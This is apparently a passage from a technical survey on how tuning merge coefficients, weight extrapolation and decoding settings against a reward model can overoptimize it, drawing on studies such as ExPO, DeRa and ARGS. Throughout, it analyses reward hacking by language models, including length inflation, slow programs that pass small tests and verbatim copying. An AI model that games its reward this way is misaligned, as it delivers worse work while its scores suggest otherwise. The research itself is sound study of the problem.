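The simple formula assumes that the developer fixes the list of settings in advance. CMA-ES instead uses early scores to choose which settings to try next, and usually scores them on the same prompts. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) explains that traditional statistical theory fails in this situation because it assumes that analysts choose their analysis independently of the data. After 1,000 trials, the right value of K is more than 1,000, because different early scores would have led the search to different settings.

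One solution is to count every setting the search could have ended on. If each of the six numbers in the merge by Akiba and colleagues lies between 0 and 1, and only its first two decimal places matter, there are about 10¹² possible merges. The formula covers all of them, whatever route the search takes, and gives 0.23σ for 1,069 problems. Answers scored as right or wrong have a σ of at most 0.5, so the winner's measured accuracy could exceed its true accuracy by at most about 11 percentage points on average.

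The actual improvement was larger than that. On 250 separate problems, the merged model solved 52.0%, compared with 30.0% for the best of the three original models and 35.2% for the same merging method with standard settings.

The protection weakens as the number of coefficients grows. At two decimal places each, p coefficients give a ln K of about 4.6p, so the limit grows with the square root of p. With 200 coefficients and the same 1,069 problems, the limit would be 1.3σ, which is too large to offer real protection. The argument gives no useful limit for a network with over a million evolved parameters, like the one Kong and colleagues propose, so their practice of using new prompts for each generation is especially important.

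Akiba and colleagues tried giving different groups of layers their own coefficients but saw no notable improvement, which they attribute to their limited data. They also added irrelevant models to the merge. Accuracy on held-out problems was 50.0% with no irrelevant models, between 46.8% and 48.4% with one to four, and 40.8% with eight. Overfitting may only partly explain the drop, because a search over more coefficients is also harder to complete in a fixed number of trials.

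### Measured gaps between search and test scores

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report enough results in *EvoGM* to compare this theory with practice. They merged ten versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, each fine-tuned on a different kind of instruction data. They compared several search methods on eight benchmarks, usually with 200 validation questions for the search and 1,000 others for the final test. Their own method trains small networks on the better and worse coefficients found so far, then uses the networks to propose new coefficients.

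The table shows how much validation accuracy exceeded test accuracy on average, calculated from the published scores. The middle column covers coefficients found by a separate search for each benchmark, and the last column covers a single set of coefficients used for all eight.

| Method | Gap with separate coefficients (points) | Gap with shared coefficients (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no search | 5.2 | 5.2 |
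| CMA-ES | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Model Swarm | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| EvoGM | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| PSO-Merging | 8.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the gap would exist without any search. The base model, which was not selected, also scored 5.2 points higher on the validation questions, probably because they were easier. Searching separately for each benchmark added 1.2 to 2.8 points to the gap. With shared coefficients, each candidate's score depended on all eight validation sets, and the extra gap disappeared.

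Much of the rest comes from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. All its validation scores are multiples of 1/70, which suggests that the search used only 70 questions. EvoGM's coefficients scored 42.9% on those questions but 22.4% on the test set, slightly worse than a standard merging method without evolutionary search. Without MMLU-Pro, searching added between −0.1 and 1.9 points to the gap.

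In these figures, as the theory predicts, a search over a few coefficients overfits noticeably with dozens of questions and hardly at all with more than a thousand. But the validation and test scores both measure accuracy, so comparing them reveals only random error, not what happens when the score itself is wrong.

### Biases that do not average out

Suppose the average proxy reward of setting k is its gold reward g_k plus a bias b_k, the reward model's average error on that setting's answers. The gold reward lost by choosing the top-scoring setting can then be as large as the random error plus the difference in bias between the chosen setting and the best one.

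Length is a likely source of such a bias, and Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, name it as a commonly reported form of overoptimization. Imagine merging a concise model with a wordy one, where λ is the weight of the wordy one. Let the gold reward be

−2(λ − 0.4)²

which is highest at λ = 0.4. Let the reward model add 0.8λ because the answers get longer. The proxy reward is then highest at λ = 0.6, where the gold reward is 0.08 below its peak. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls, which is overoptimization in the strict sense. Scoring five million prompts instead of 500 would only locate the wrong peak more precisely.

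If the gold reward is −c(λ − λ*)² and the bias is sλ, tuning misses the best coefficient λ* by s/(2c) and loses s²/(4c) of gold reward, unless it reaches the end of the range first. Halving the bias cuts the loss to a quarter. A slight preference for length does little harm if quality falls steeply on either side of its peak, but it can move the chosen coefficient far from λ* if quality is nearly flat.

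Scoring the winner again on fresh prompts would not reveal the problem, because the reward model would have the same bias. The developer needs a different measure, such as human ratings or a reward model trained on other data. Searching on a smaller model probably wouldn't help either. If the merge coefficients change answer length similarly at both sizes, the bias will transfer with the coefficients.

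Akiba and colleagues ran into a different kind of systematic error. They took their math problems from GSM8K, but the math models they were merging had already been trained on its training set, so high accuracy on that set partly reflected memorization. Their early attempts to use it for the search did not work well. More problems from the same set would not have helped, so they translated unused problems from the test set instead.

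None of these merging studies plots gold reward against proxy reward as the coefficients vary, so the claim that tuning merge coefficients can overoptimize a reward model rests on the argument above and on evidence from other methods. A researcher could test the claim with little compute by training two models on proxy rewards, merging them at eleven values of λ, and scoring 1,000 answers from each merge with both the proxy and a gold model. That takes 11,000 answers, compared with the 12.5 million that Coste and colleagues scored for their best-of-n curves.

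### Averaging back towards the reference model

Merging can also reduce optimization. If training has pushed a model past the peak in gold reward, averaging its weights with those of the reference model moves it part of the way back. The square root of the KL divergence is roughly proportional to η under the approximation above, so lowering η from 1 to 0 should move the model steadily back along the horizontal axis of Gao and colleagues' curves. The merged model may not have the same gold reward as the model at an earlier point in training, but the developer can try different amounts of optimization without retraining.

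Wolf and colleagues tested this idea with a gold model in a study of iterated RLHF, in which the developer repeatedly collects new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrains the reward model, and runs reinforcement learning again. The language model had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each of four rounds collected preferences for 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Most configurations had eight random seeds. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero.

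The researchers compared three ways to start the next round, which correspond to three ranges of η:

| Starting point for each round | η | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model | 0 | Most robust, with the least overoptimization |
| An average of the last round's starting and final weights | Between 0 and 1 | Steady improvement on average, but not as good as restarting |
| The final model from the last round | 1 | No recovery, with average gold reward never above zero in the last two rounds |

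Averaging therefore did better than continuing from an overoptimized model, but worse than discarding the previous round's training. It also failed for the random seeds that had overoptimized most severely, possibly because the average keeps part of every change from training, including those that exploit the reward model. If those changes are large enough, even a fraction of them can dominate the model's behavior. Each new round also started from the previous average, so the divergence from the reference model accumulated.

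Averaging worked considerably better with the 160-million-parameter proxy. Wolf and colleagues suggest that larger reward models lead to milder overoptimization, which leaves less damage to undo. They think averaging might match or outperform restarting after more rounds, but did not test this.

These results are the closest available evidence on how a merge coefficient affects gold reward, but they are indirect because the models were trained further after averaging, using reinforcement learning with a newly trained reward model, before their gold reward was measured. The results show how good a starting point each average was for that training. They don't measure how much gold reward a developer could recover by averaging an overoptimized model with its reference model and using the result without further training.

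## Extrapolation strength

Extrapolation moves a trained model's weights further from the reference model, in the direction that training moved them. This strengthens the effect of training, whereas averaging the two models weakens it. Extrapolation can amplify a bias the model has already learned, and going too far can break the model. A developer who tunes the extrapolation strength by reward score is likely to notice a broken model, because its score drops, but may not notice an amplified bias.

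### The first-order argument

Zheng and colleagues call their method ExPO, short for model extrapolation. With θ₀ and θ₁ again standing for the weights before and after preference training, the new weights are

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

They derived this formula by reversing interpolation. When they averaged the weights of the two models, the resulting model's reward usually fell between those of the originals. They therefore treated θ₁ as an average of θ₀ and some better model θ₂, and solved for θ₂. For example, if θ₁ lies three quarters of the way from θ₀ to θ₂, then α is 1/3.

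To justify the method, they write Ω(θ) for the quality of the model with weights θ, and Δθ for θ₁ − θ₀. For a small α,

Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α · ∇Ω(θ₁) · Δθ

The gradient ∇Ω(θ₁) points in the direction in which quality rises fastest. Extrapolation helps if the gradient has a positive component along Δθ, meaning quality was still rising in that direction when training stopped. The researchers think this is common because KL penalties and noisy reward signals keep training from reaching the best point.

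The argument gives no indication of how far to go. For that, the next term of the expansion is needed, which makes the change in quality roughly

gα − ½cα²

Here g is the slope at the trained model, and c measures how fast the slope declines. Quality peaks at α = g/c and returns to its starting level at α = 2g/c. If training has already passed the best point on the line, g is negative and every positive α makes the model worse.

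Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping αΔθ small compared with the weights. But a small relative change to billions of weights can change a model's behavior a great deal, so this does not ensure that the first-order approximation is accurate. Under the approximation used earlier for merging, the KL divergence from the starting model is proportional to (1 + α)², so an α of 0.5 multiplies the trained model's divergence by 2.25, and an α of 2.5 multiplies it by about 12.

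### Tuning with an uninvolved reward model

The researchers applied ExPO to 12 open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the α that gave the highest average reward on development prompts. To reduce the risk of reward hacking, they scored the responses with a highly ranked public reward model that had not been used to label preference data or provide rewards when training any of the 12 models.

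It helps to tune α with a different reward model from the one used in training. Suppose the training reward model overrates answers that sound confident. Training against it puts some tendency to sound confident into Δθ, and a larger α strengthens that tendency. The extra confidence will raise the score if the developer tunes α with the same reward model, but it may not if they use one with different errors.

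The precaution does not help with errors that both reward models share. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) calls length bias a particularly prevalent form of reward hacking, and two reward models trained on separate sets of human comparisons could easily both learn it.

Chance had little effect on the choice of α, because picking the best of five settings on 1,000 prompts overestimates its proxy reward by at most 0.06 standard deviations on average. The search range mattered more. For seven of the 12 models, the best α was 0.5, the largest value tried, so their proxy reward might have kept rising beyond it. The smallest value tried was 0.1, so the search excluded leaving a model unchanged or moving it back towards θ₀.

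### Raw and length-controlled win rates

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 baseline. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. The scores are outdated because newer systems have overtaken these models, but the difference between the two win rates is still informative.

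| Model | Chosen α | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-20b | 0.5 | 36.1 → 46.2 (+10.1) | 24.9 → 27.2 (+2.4) |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 0.5 | 15.4 → 23.0 (+7.6) | 21.2 → 25.7 (+4.5) |
| llama3-8b-iter | 0.3 | 29.2 → 32.7 (+3.5) | 36.0 → 37.8 (+1.8) |
| starling-7b-beta | 0.5 | 26.6 → 29.6 (+3.0) | 25.8 → 26.4 (+0.7) |
| zephyr-7b-alpha | 0.3 | 6.7 → 10.6 (+3.8) | 10.0 → 13.6 (+3.6) |

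Across all 12 models, the win rate rose by an average of 4.4 points raw and 2.1 points length-controlled, so controlling for length removes about half of the gain. It removes about three quarters of the gain for internlm2-20b and almost none for zephyr-7b-alpha. The raw win rate of internlm2-20b was 11 points above its length-controlled win rate before extrapolation and 19 points above it afterwards, as one would expect if training had made the model write long answers and extrapolation amplified that tendency.

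These results neither demonstrate overoptimization nor rule it out. Overoptimization requires the gold reward to fall, but the length-controlled win rate, the better substitute for human judgment here, rose for all 12 models. Its rank correlation with human votes on a public comparison site is 0.98. However, the researchers ran AlpacaEval at only one value of α per model. The length-controlled win rate of starling-7b-beta might have risen steadily to its small gain at α = 0.5, or peaked at 0.2 and then declined.

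Accuracy on the GSM8K math problems, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, rose for six of the models and fell for the other six. It rose from 14.0% to 28.3% for zephyr-7b-alpha but dropped from 67.3% to 59.6% for llama3-8b-iter, even though both of the latter's win rates rose. The reward model had scored answers to general instructions, so the drop is best seen as a side effect that the tuning did not measure.

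### Sweeps over α

Zheng and colleagues also ran controlled experiments that covered a much wider range of α. They used DPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter starting model on different fractions of a 61,000-comparison dataset, then extrapolated each trained model.

| Share of data | Reward before | Best α | Reward at best α | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.13 | 25 | 4.79 | 9.1 → 14.7 |
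| 10% | 3.59 | 8 | 5.82 | 10.4 → 16.3 |
| 20% | 4.37 | 2.5 | 6.08 | 12.9 → 21.3 |
| 40% | 5.30 | 0.5 | 5.80 | 14.6 → 16.6 |
| 100% | 5.66 | 0.3 | 5.81 | 17.3 → 20.2 |

The highest reward, 6.08, came from the model trained on 20% of the data. After extrapolation, this model also had a higher length-controlled win rate than the fully trained model did with or without extrapolation.

The model trained on 5% of the data had probably not moved far from its starting point, which may be why an α as large as 25 worked for it. If the distance a model moves is proportional to the amount of data, the five best settings all put the model between 0.6 and 1.3 times as far from the starting point as full training does. The paper doesn't report the distances, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the effect of a given α depends on how long the model trained, so a developer can't safely copy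 α from one model to another.

Even a very small α made the answers of the model trained on 40% of the data far longer, without a lasting improvement in reward. The best rewards in these sweeps usually came with average lengths of 500 to 600 tokens. In the training data, preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, and the researchers speculate that the model had learned to use length as a shortcut. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, since the fully trained model gained more in length-controlled win rate than the 40% model did. Training on 20% of the data with a higher learning rate or for more passes produced a similar pattern. The reward was higher before extrapolation, but the peak after extrapolation was lower, and a small α again lengthened the answers.

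The table also shows that some models of different quality received nearly the same reward. After extrapolation, the models trained on 10%, 40% and 100% of the data had rewards between 5.80 and 5.82, but their length-controlled win rates were 16.3%, 16.6% and 20.2%. The extrapolated 10% model had a higher reward than the fully trained model before extrapolation (5.82 against 5.66) but a lower length-controlled win rate (16.3% against 17.3%). Its raw win rate was higher (17.9% against 14.7%), so length probably explains the disagreement. This is only weak evidence that the reward model can score a worse setting higher, because the comparison is between two training runs rather than two points on one curve, and a one-point difference could be noise.

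The reward score also fell when α became too large. A developer following the score would have stopped increasing α at that point, so the results at the largest values of α are not overoptimization. The score may have fallen partly because the reward model does not add a fixed bonus for extra length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports that the relationship between length and reward is nonlinear.

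More recent training still produces the same bias. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with standard GRPO, and its average answer on one chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified GRPO that rescales rewards to discourage length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no increase in length (1,178 tokens on average). A model trained the second way would be a better starting point for extrapolation, because Δθ would contain much less of the tendency to write at length.

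### Extrapolating away from reward hacking

The direction Δθ in ExPO combines everything that preference training changed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team at Meta FAIR, builds a direction that mostly isolates a single bias. The team trained models to solve competitive programming problems. A brute-force program can pass tests with small inputs but run out of time on large ones, so a reward based only on small tests encourages a form of reward hacking in which the model writes programs that are much too slow.

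Starting from one checkpoint, the team trained separate models on looser or stricter rewards. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, and the strictest required it to pass every test. They then ran every model's programs on full test suites. On hard problems, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on tests with inputs under 1,000 characters exceeded the time or memory limit in 17.3% of attempts and gave wrong answers or crashed in 37.5%. When the reward included all tests, these figures were 8.7% and 49.0%. Stricter rewards mostly replaced time and memory failures with wrong answers and crashes, and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

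A program that runs out of time may also contain a bug, so the team reran such programs with 100 times the time limit and had a language model judge the ones that still failed. Depending on the setup, this moved 5% to 32% of the slow programs into the incorrect group, but the trade-off remained.

Next, they combined the weights of two of these models:

θ = (1 − α)θ_loose + αθ_strict

An α of 0 gives the model trained on loose tests and an α of 1 gives the one trained on strict tests, so an α of 1.5 corresponds to an ExPO strength of 0.5. For a 32-billion-parameter model that could run code while solving a problem, the solve rate was nearly flat from α = −0.5 to α = 1.5. As α rose across this range, including beyond the two trained models, slow programs became rarer and incorrect ones more common. Outside this range the trend continued, but the solve rate dropped and format errors rose sharply,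 mostly because the model ran out of tokens before finishing. The stable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Extrapolation can therefore suppress this form of reward hacking as well as amplify it. On problems that both models solved, correct programs at α = 2 ran 1.14 times as fast on average as those from the strict model, and 1.30 times as fast where the strict model's program took more than a second. A developer could train a model on a flawed reward, subtract its weights from those of a better-trained model, and extrapolate along the difference to move further away from the flaw. However, they would have to know what the flaw is and be able to build a reward without it. Programmers can add larger tests, but it is much harder to build a reward model that is certain to have no length bias. In this case, extrapolation also produced more incorrect programs and did not increase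 the total number of problems solved.

The same experiment suggests that a developer who chose α with the flawed reward would probably pick a value below zero. A negative α makes slow programs more common, and small tests accept many of them. The team did not run this search. Within the stable range, the proxy reward would rise while the true solve rate, which is the gold reward here, stayed about the same, so the proxy would overstate the benefit.

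The stable range also depends on the direction. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues repeated the procedure with two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained to succeed on the first attempt and the other to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Interpolating between them produced a smooth trade-off. At α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, which had caused no visible harm in the main experiment, both the first-attempt success rate and the success rate within 100 attempts got worse.

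### Models trained with verifiable rewards

Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the weights tend to change roughly linearly during this training. In their main example, a straight line accounted for at least 70% of the variation over time in more than 70% of the weights. They attribute this to noise in the rewards, which makes fine details average out over many steps, so training keeps pushing the weights in the same general direction.

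If the path is nearly straight, a developer should be able to predict later weights from two early checkpoints. With W(t) for the weights at training step t, the prediction for a later step t′ is

W(t′) = W(t₀) + β(W(t₁) − W(t₀)), where β = (t′ − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

When t₀ is the start of training, β − 1 is the same as ExPO's α. The researchers extrapolated from steps 0 and 300 and measured accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Accuracy rose until the extrapolation target reached around step 900, an α of about 2, and then fell. They attribute the fall to errors in the estimated direction, which grow in proportion to β, and they recommend tuning β on a validation set because the best value depends heavily on the task.

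Neither of the paper's two headline gains comes from extrapolating the weights once and using the result. The average improvement of 4.2%, which is relative and equals about 1.9 percentage points, comes from combining the checkpoints' outputs instead of their weights. The 6.1-fold speedup comes from alternating 20 steps of training with extrapolations of 100 steps, so that each new round of training corrected the direction of extrapolation. This procedure reached 38% accuracy after 180 training steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training.

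In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared extrapolation after different kinds of training. They trained five Qwen base models on about 50,000 math problems, then multiplied the change in the weights by a coefficient λ between 0 and 2. A λ of 1 gives the trained model, so ExPO's α is λ − 1. They looked for coefficients at which the scaled model beat the trained model on both math and general tasks. These were above 1 for models trained with RLVR and below 1 for models trained to imitate written solutions, which did better when moved part of the way back toward the base model.

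The difference makes sense because imitation had damaged other abilities more. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered average accuracy on general tasks from 51.4% to 48.5%, while RLVR raised it slightly to 52.1%. But the imitation runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, and Xu and colleagues note that learning rates and training progress can affect which coefficients work best. They also identified good coefficients using the same benchmark scores they reported, with one training run per model and only three values above 1, so some of the reported improvements could be luck. Further extrapolation often reduced math accuracy.

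These studies provide little evidence about learned reward models. In RLVR the reward is close to the gold reward, since both depend on whether the answer is right, so a decline at large coefficients more likely comes from damage to the model than from a flawed score. Wang and colleagues leave open whether training against a learned reward model follows equally straight paths. If it does, extrapolation would approximate a longer run against the same reward model and should eventually overoptimize in much the same way.

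### Bias and breakdown

Amplified bias and general breakdown look different on a plot of reward against α. When extrapolation amplifies a bias that the reward model shares, the proxy reward can keep rising after the gold reward has started to fall. When the model breaks down, both rewards fall. Zheng and colleagues saw an extreme breakdown, visible in the reward score, when they extrapolated between two models fine-tuned from different base models. Extrapolating from a base model to its fine-tuned version also lowered the reward, probably because that kind of training does not aim at human preferences.

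A reward model is therefore a reasonable safeguard against breakdown, but not against a bias it shares. As with merge coefficients, a bias that grows steadily with the setting moves the proxy's peak past the gold peak. If the gold reward changes by gα − ½cα² and the reward model adds an undeserved bonus of bα, the gain in gold reward at the proxy's peak is

(g² − b²)/(2c)

while the best possible gain is g²/(2c). The table gives an example with g = 1 and c = 2, where the gold reward peaks at α = 0.5.

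| Bias b | α with the highest proxy reward | Change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.19 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | −0.31 |

When the bias is half as steep as the true improvement, the developer loses only a quarter of the gain. When the bias is steeper than the true improvement, the tuned model is worse than the starting model. Limiting the search range offers some protection. If the developer had tried nothing above 0.5, they would have chosen 0.5 in all four cases and kept the full gain, but only because the gold peak in this example is at 0.5.

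Breakdown can also limit the damage from bias, because it makes the proxy reward start to fall sooner. In the formula, a larger c reduces the amount lost. The wider stable range of the 32-billion-parameter coding models suggests that larger models may be able to be extrapolated further before they break down. That would be useful if the direction is good, but it would also let a bias grow larger before the reward score starts to fall.

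None of these studies plots a proxy reward and a gold reward together as α varies. Zheng and colleagues measured the proxy reward over the whole range of α but win rates at only one value. The coding and math studies measured correctness across the range of α but did not use a learned reward model. It is therefore unknown how large b is in practice or how often it exceeds g.

The risk is greatest for a model that training has already pushed past its gold peak. Its g is negative, so every positive α lowers the gold reward, but the proxy reward still rises at first if b is larger than |g|.

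## Decoding settings

Some decoding settings, such as temperature, involve a reward model only if a developer uses its scores to tune them, while others apply the reward to every token. Decoding-time realignment imitates training with a different KL penalty, so its setting can be compared directly with the reinforcement learning curves.

### Mixing two models to imitate retraining

The penalty coefficient β in RLHF determines how far a model moves from the reference model, and finding a good value normally requires training a separate model for each value tried. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeRa, which avoids this by using only the reference model and one trained model.

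Write π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of answer y, and π_β(y) for the probability under the ideal model trained with penalty β. Exponential tilting gives

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y)/β = ln(π_β(y) / π_ref(y)) + ln Z

Training with a penalty of β/λ would multiply the left-hand side by λ. Putting that into the tilting formula gives, up to a constant,

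π_ref(y) · (π_β(y) / π_ref(y))^λ = π_ref(y)^(1 − λ) · π_β(y)^λ

Ideal models trained with different penalties are therefore all geometric mixtures of the reference model and a single trained model. A mixing weight of λ = 0 gives the reference model, and λ = 1 gives the trained one. At λ = 0.5 the mixture matches a model trained with twice the penalty, and at λ = 2 it matches one trained with half the penalty. The reward model no longer appears in the formula, so the developer doesn't need it to generate text.

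Sampling whole answers directly from this mixture is infeasible for the same reason as sampling from a tilted distribution, so DeRa applies the formula to one token at a time. A language model computes a logit, or unnormalized log-probability, for every possible next token. DeRa adds λ times the trained model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's and samples the next token from the resulting distribution. Running both models doubles decoding time and memory.

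### Why a large λ should overoptimize

In the reinforcement learning runs by Gao and colleagues, models trained with a weaker KL penalty ended further along the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. Setting λ above 1 imitates a weaker penalty, so it should also move the model further along the curve, and past the peak in gold reward if λ is large enough.

If proxy rewards are roughly normally distributed, the KL divergence of the ideal mixture grows as λ². For example, if training moved a model 4 nats and gold reward peaks at 9 nats, the best λ is 1.5, while λ = 3 would move the model to 36 nats.

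The developer cannot detect this from the proxy reward. Under the ideal mixture, the average proxy reward never falls as λ increases, because its rate of change is the variance of the proxy reward divided by β. A developer who tuned λ by proxy reward would therefore always choose the largest value they tried.

Two things weaken the link to the reinforcement learning curve. First, the derivation assumes the trained model is the ideal solution, but training also changes a model in ways unrelated to the reward, and a large λ amplifies those changes too. Second, the method works token by token, which introduces error because the formula for each token ignores what can follow it.

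For example, suppose an answer can begin with word A or word B, and the reference model picks each half the time. Every answer that begins with A has a proxy reward of 1. Of those that begin with B, one in ten has a reward of 3 and the rest have 0. With β = 1, the ideal trained model begins with B 52% of the time. A model retrained with a third of that penalty would begin with B 98% of the time, because it would almost always follow B with an answer worth 3. DeRa with λ = 3 chooses the first word using only that word's probabilities under the reference model and the β = 1 model. These are nearly the same, so DeRa begins with B just 55% of the time. Its average proxy reward is 2.1, against 2.95 for the retrained model, so in this case DeRa optimizes less than its λ suggests.

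### Realigned and retrained models compared

Liu and colleagues first tested DeRa with a deliberately poor reward. They trained a small model to summarize news articles, with a reward of 0 for summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long and −1 for all others. As λ rose, the realigned models earned higher rewards, as did models retrained with the matching penalties, and the two groups' summaries had similar length distributions. A larger model, PaLM 2, compared the summaries with those of the reference model, and the win rate fell for both groups.

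Here a decoding setting caused overoptimization, but the reward was a fixed rule that contained almost no information about quality. The experiment shows that DeRa can reproduce the harm retraining would do, but not how soon that harm would appear with a learned reward model.

Their second experiment used a learned reward model and summaries of Reddit posts. The original penalty was 0.1, and they tried six values of λ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. Some values of λ above 1 produced better summaries than the trained model, and retraining with weaker penalties confirmed the improvement, so the original training had stopped short of the peak. For a DPO-trained version of the model, the DeRa results instead favored a λ below 1.

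The win rates of realigned and retrained models stayed close even above λ = 1. The researchers also measured the share of summary pairs in which a model gave the human-preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token. On this measure, the gap between the models widened as λ increased, as one would expect from the token-by-token approximation. The researchers plotted only these two measures for the summaries, so the results don't show where the proxy reward and the judged quality diverge.

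At the highest values of λ, the text broke down. In one task, PaLM 2 had to rewrite a list of arguments as natural prose without adding any new ones. The reward model for this task ranked a faithful paragraph above an unfaithful one 98.6% of the time. In the researchers' example, the model added arguments of its own at λ = 0.011 and wrote faithful prose at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word, with stray numbers and fragments between them. The researchers class the copying as reward hacking. A copy adds no new arguments, so it can still score well for faithfulness even though it isn't the natural prose the developer wanted.

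The stray fragments probably have a different cause. If training happened to raise the odds of a wrong token over the right one by 50%, λ = 10 multiplies those odds by about 58. At λ = 10, the chat model Zephyr-7b misspelled words and ran them together while warning a user against making a fake credit card.

### Choosing λ on validation data

For Zephyr-7b, Liu and colleagues tried eleven values of λ from 0 to 2 and had GPT-4 score the model's answers to the MT-Bench chat questions. The original model, at λ = 1, was already close to the best score. The score at λ = 0.5 was nearly as high, and they expected a stronger penalty to preserve abilities that preference training tends to damage. To check, they retrained the model with twice the penalty.

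| Model | MT-Bench (1–10) | GSM8K math accuracy (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Not listed | 36.5 | 59.8 |
| Original Zephyr (λ = 1) | 7.37 | 12.7 | 59.2 |
| Retrained to match λ = 0.5 | 7.23 | 30.0 | 61.6 |

Retraining recovered most of the lost math accuracy but lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.14 points, so a developer looking only at the chat score would have kept λ = 1. The search for λ used GPT-4 as a separate judge, which was essential because choosing λ by the proxy reward being optimized would always favor a larger value. GPT-4 is also an imperfect proxy, with a known preference for longer answers.

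Averaging the two models' weights instead of their logits needs only one model at decoding time, but it scored worse. The two methods therefore have different quality curves, even for the same pair of models and the same coefficient.

### Applying the reward to each token

DeRa uses a reward that training has already built into a model. Other methods leave the reference model unchanged and use a scorer during generation. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that token-level guidance is slow because the reward model has to score every candidate token at every step.

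In *ARGS*, by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), the score of a candidate token is

language model score + w · r(text so far plus the token)

and the simplest version picks the highest-scoring of the k most likely tokens. The guidance weight w sets the optimization pressure. At w = 0 the reward has no effect, and at a very large w the reward model alone chooses among the k candidates.

Khanov and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a reward model with about 75% accuracy on held-out human preferences. As w increased, the average reward rose and then fell, and high values of w also made answers less relevant to the prompt. Unlike in the ideal mixture, the proxy reward can fall here because choosing the best token at each step does not produce the best whole answer. The researchers suspect that a high w favors short-term reward.

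The ARGS paper uses w = 1.5 and k = 10 because these settings gave the highest average reward on validation prompts. It reports a 19.6% higher reward than decoding without guidance, but a percentage means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. GPT-4 also compared answers on 300 prompts, and ARGS won or tied 64% of the time against greedy decoding and 55% against top-p sampling. GPT-4 judged only answers generated with w = 1.5, so the comparison doesn't show whether a smaller weight would have done better. If quality peaked at a smaller weight than the proxy reward did, choosing w by reward would have set it too high.

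*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) addresses the short-sightedness by training a separate network, a prefix scorer, to predict the finished answer's reward. The method then multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by exp(λV), where V is the predicted reward after adding that token. This is the ideal solution when the KL penalty applies token by token, but it differs from tilting whole answers. In the earlier example, V is 1 after word A and 0.3 after word B. With λ = 3, controlled decoding begins with B 11% of the time, compared with 98% for the tilted distribution, because it doesn't account for the chance of steering towards the rare answers worth 3. The same λ can therefore produce very different results in different methods.

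Their second version works in blocks. The reference model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the prefix scorer picks one, and the process repeats until the answer ends. The KL divergence is at most

(ln K − (K − 1)/K) · number of blocks

With K = 6 and an answer of four blocks, that limit is 3.8 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 125 complete answers to reach the same divergence. Best-of-6 can make a faulty answer at most six times as likely as under the reference model, but four rounds of selection among six blocks can make it up to 6⁴, or 1,296, times as likely. Because the effects of each round compound, selecting more often takes less sampling to reach a given divergence but also increases the risk of choosing a faulty answer.

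When the reward was the length of the answer, blockwise decoding with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-50. For helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a large version of PaLM 2, blockwise decoding improved substantially on the reference model but did not match best-of-n at the same divergence. Shorter blocks generally made the trade-off worse. One likely reason is that the prefix scorer was less accurate than the original reward model, agreeing with human preferences on 63% of test pairs compared with 71%.

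Mudgal and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence, so this is one of the few guidance methods with a quality curve. But they limited the comparison to KL divergences below 10 nats because models show significant signs of overfitting beyond that. The curve therefore stops before the range where a decline would be expected.

### Guidance in image generation

Diffusion image generators start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Reward guidance pushes each step towards a higher predicted reward, and the guidance scale sets how strongly. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) describes the familiar result that images score higher but become unrealistic or degenerate as the scale increases.

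The paper also shows that standard guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution. Most implementations estimate the push from a small number of samples, and the paper proves for a simple case with normal distributions that this estimate alone causes significant reward hacking. In mixtures of distinct kinds of image, guidance also cannot give a distant, high-reward kind its proper weight. Some of the harm therefore comes from the approximation, and a better reward model would not remove it.

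### Searching over reasoning steps

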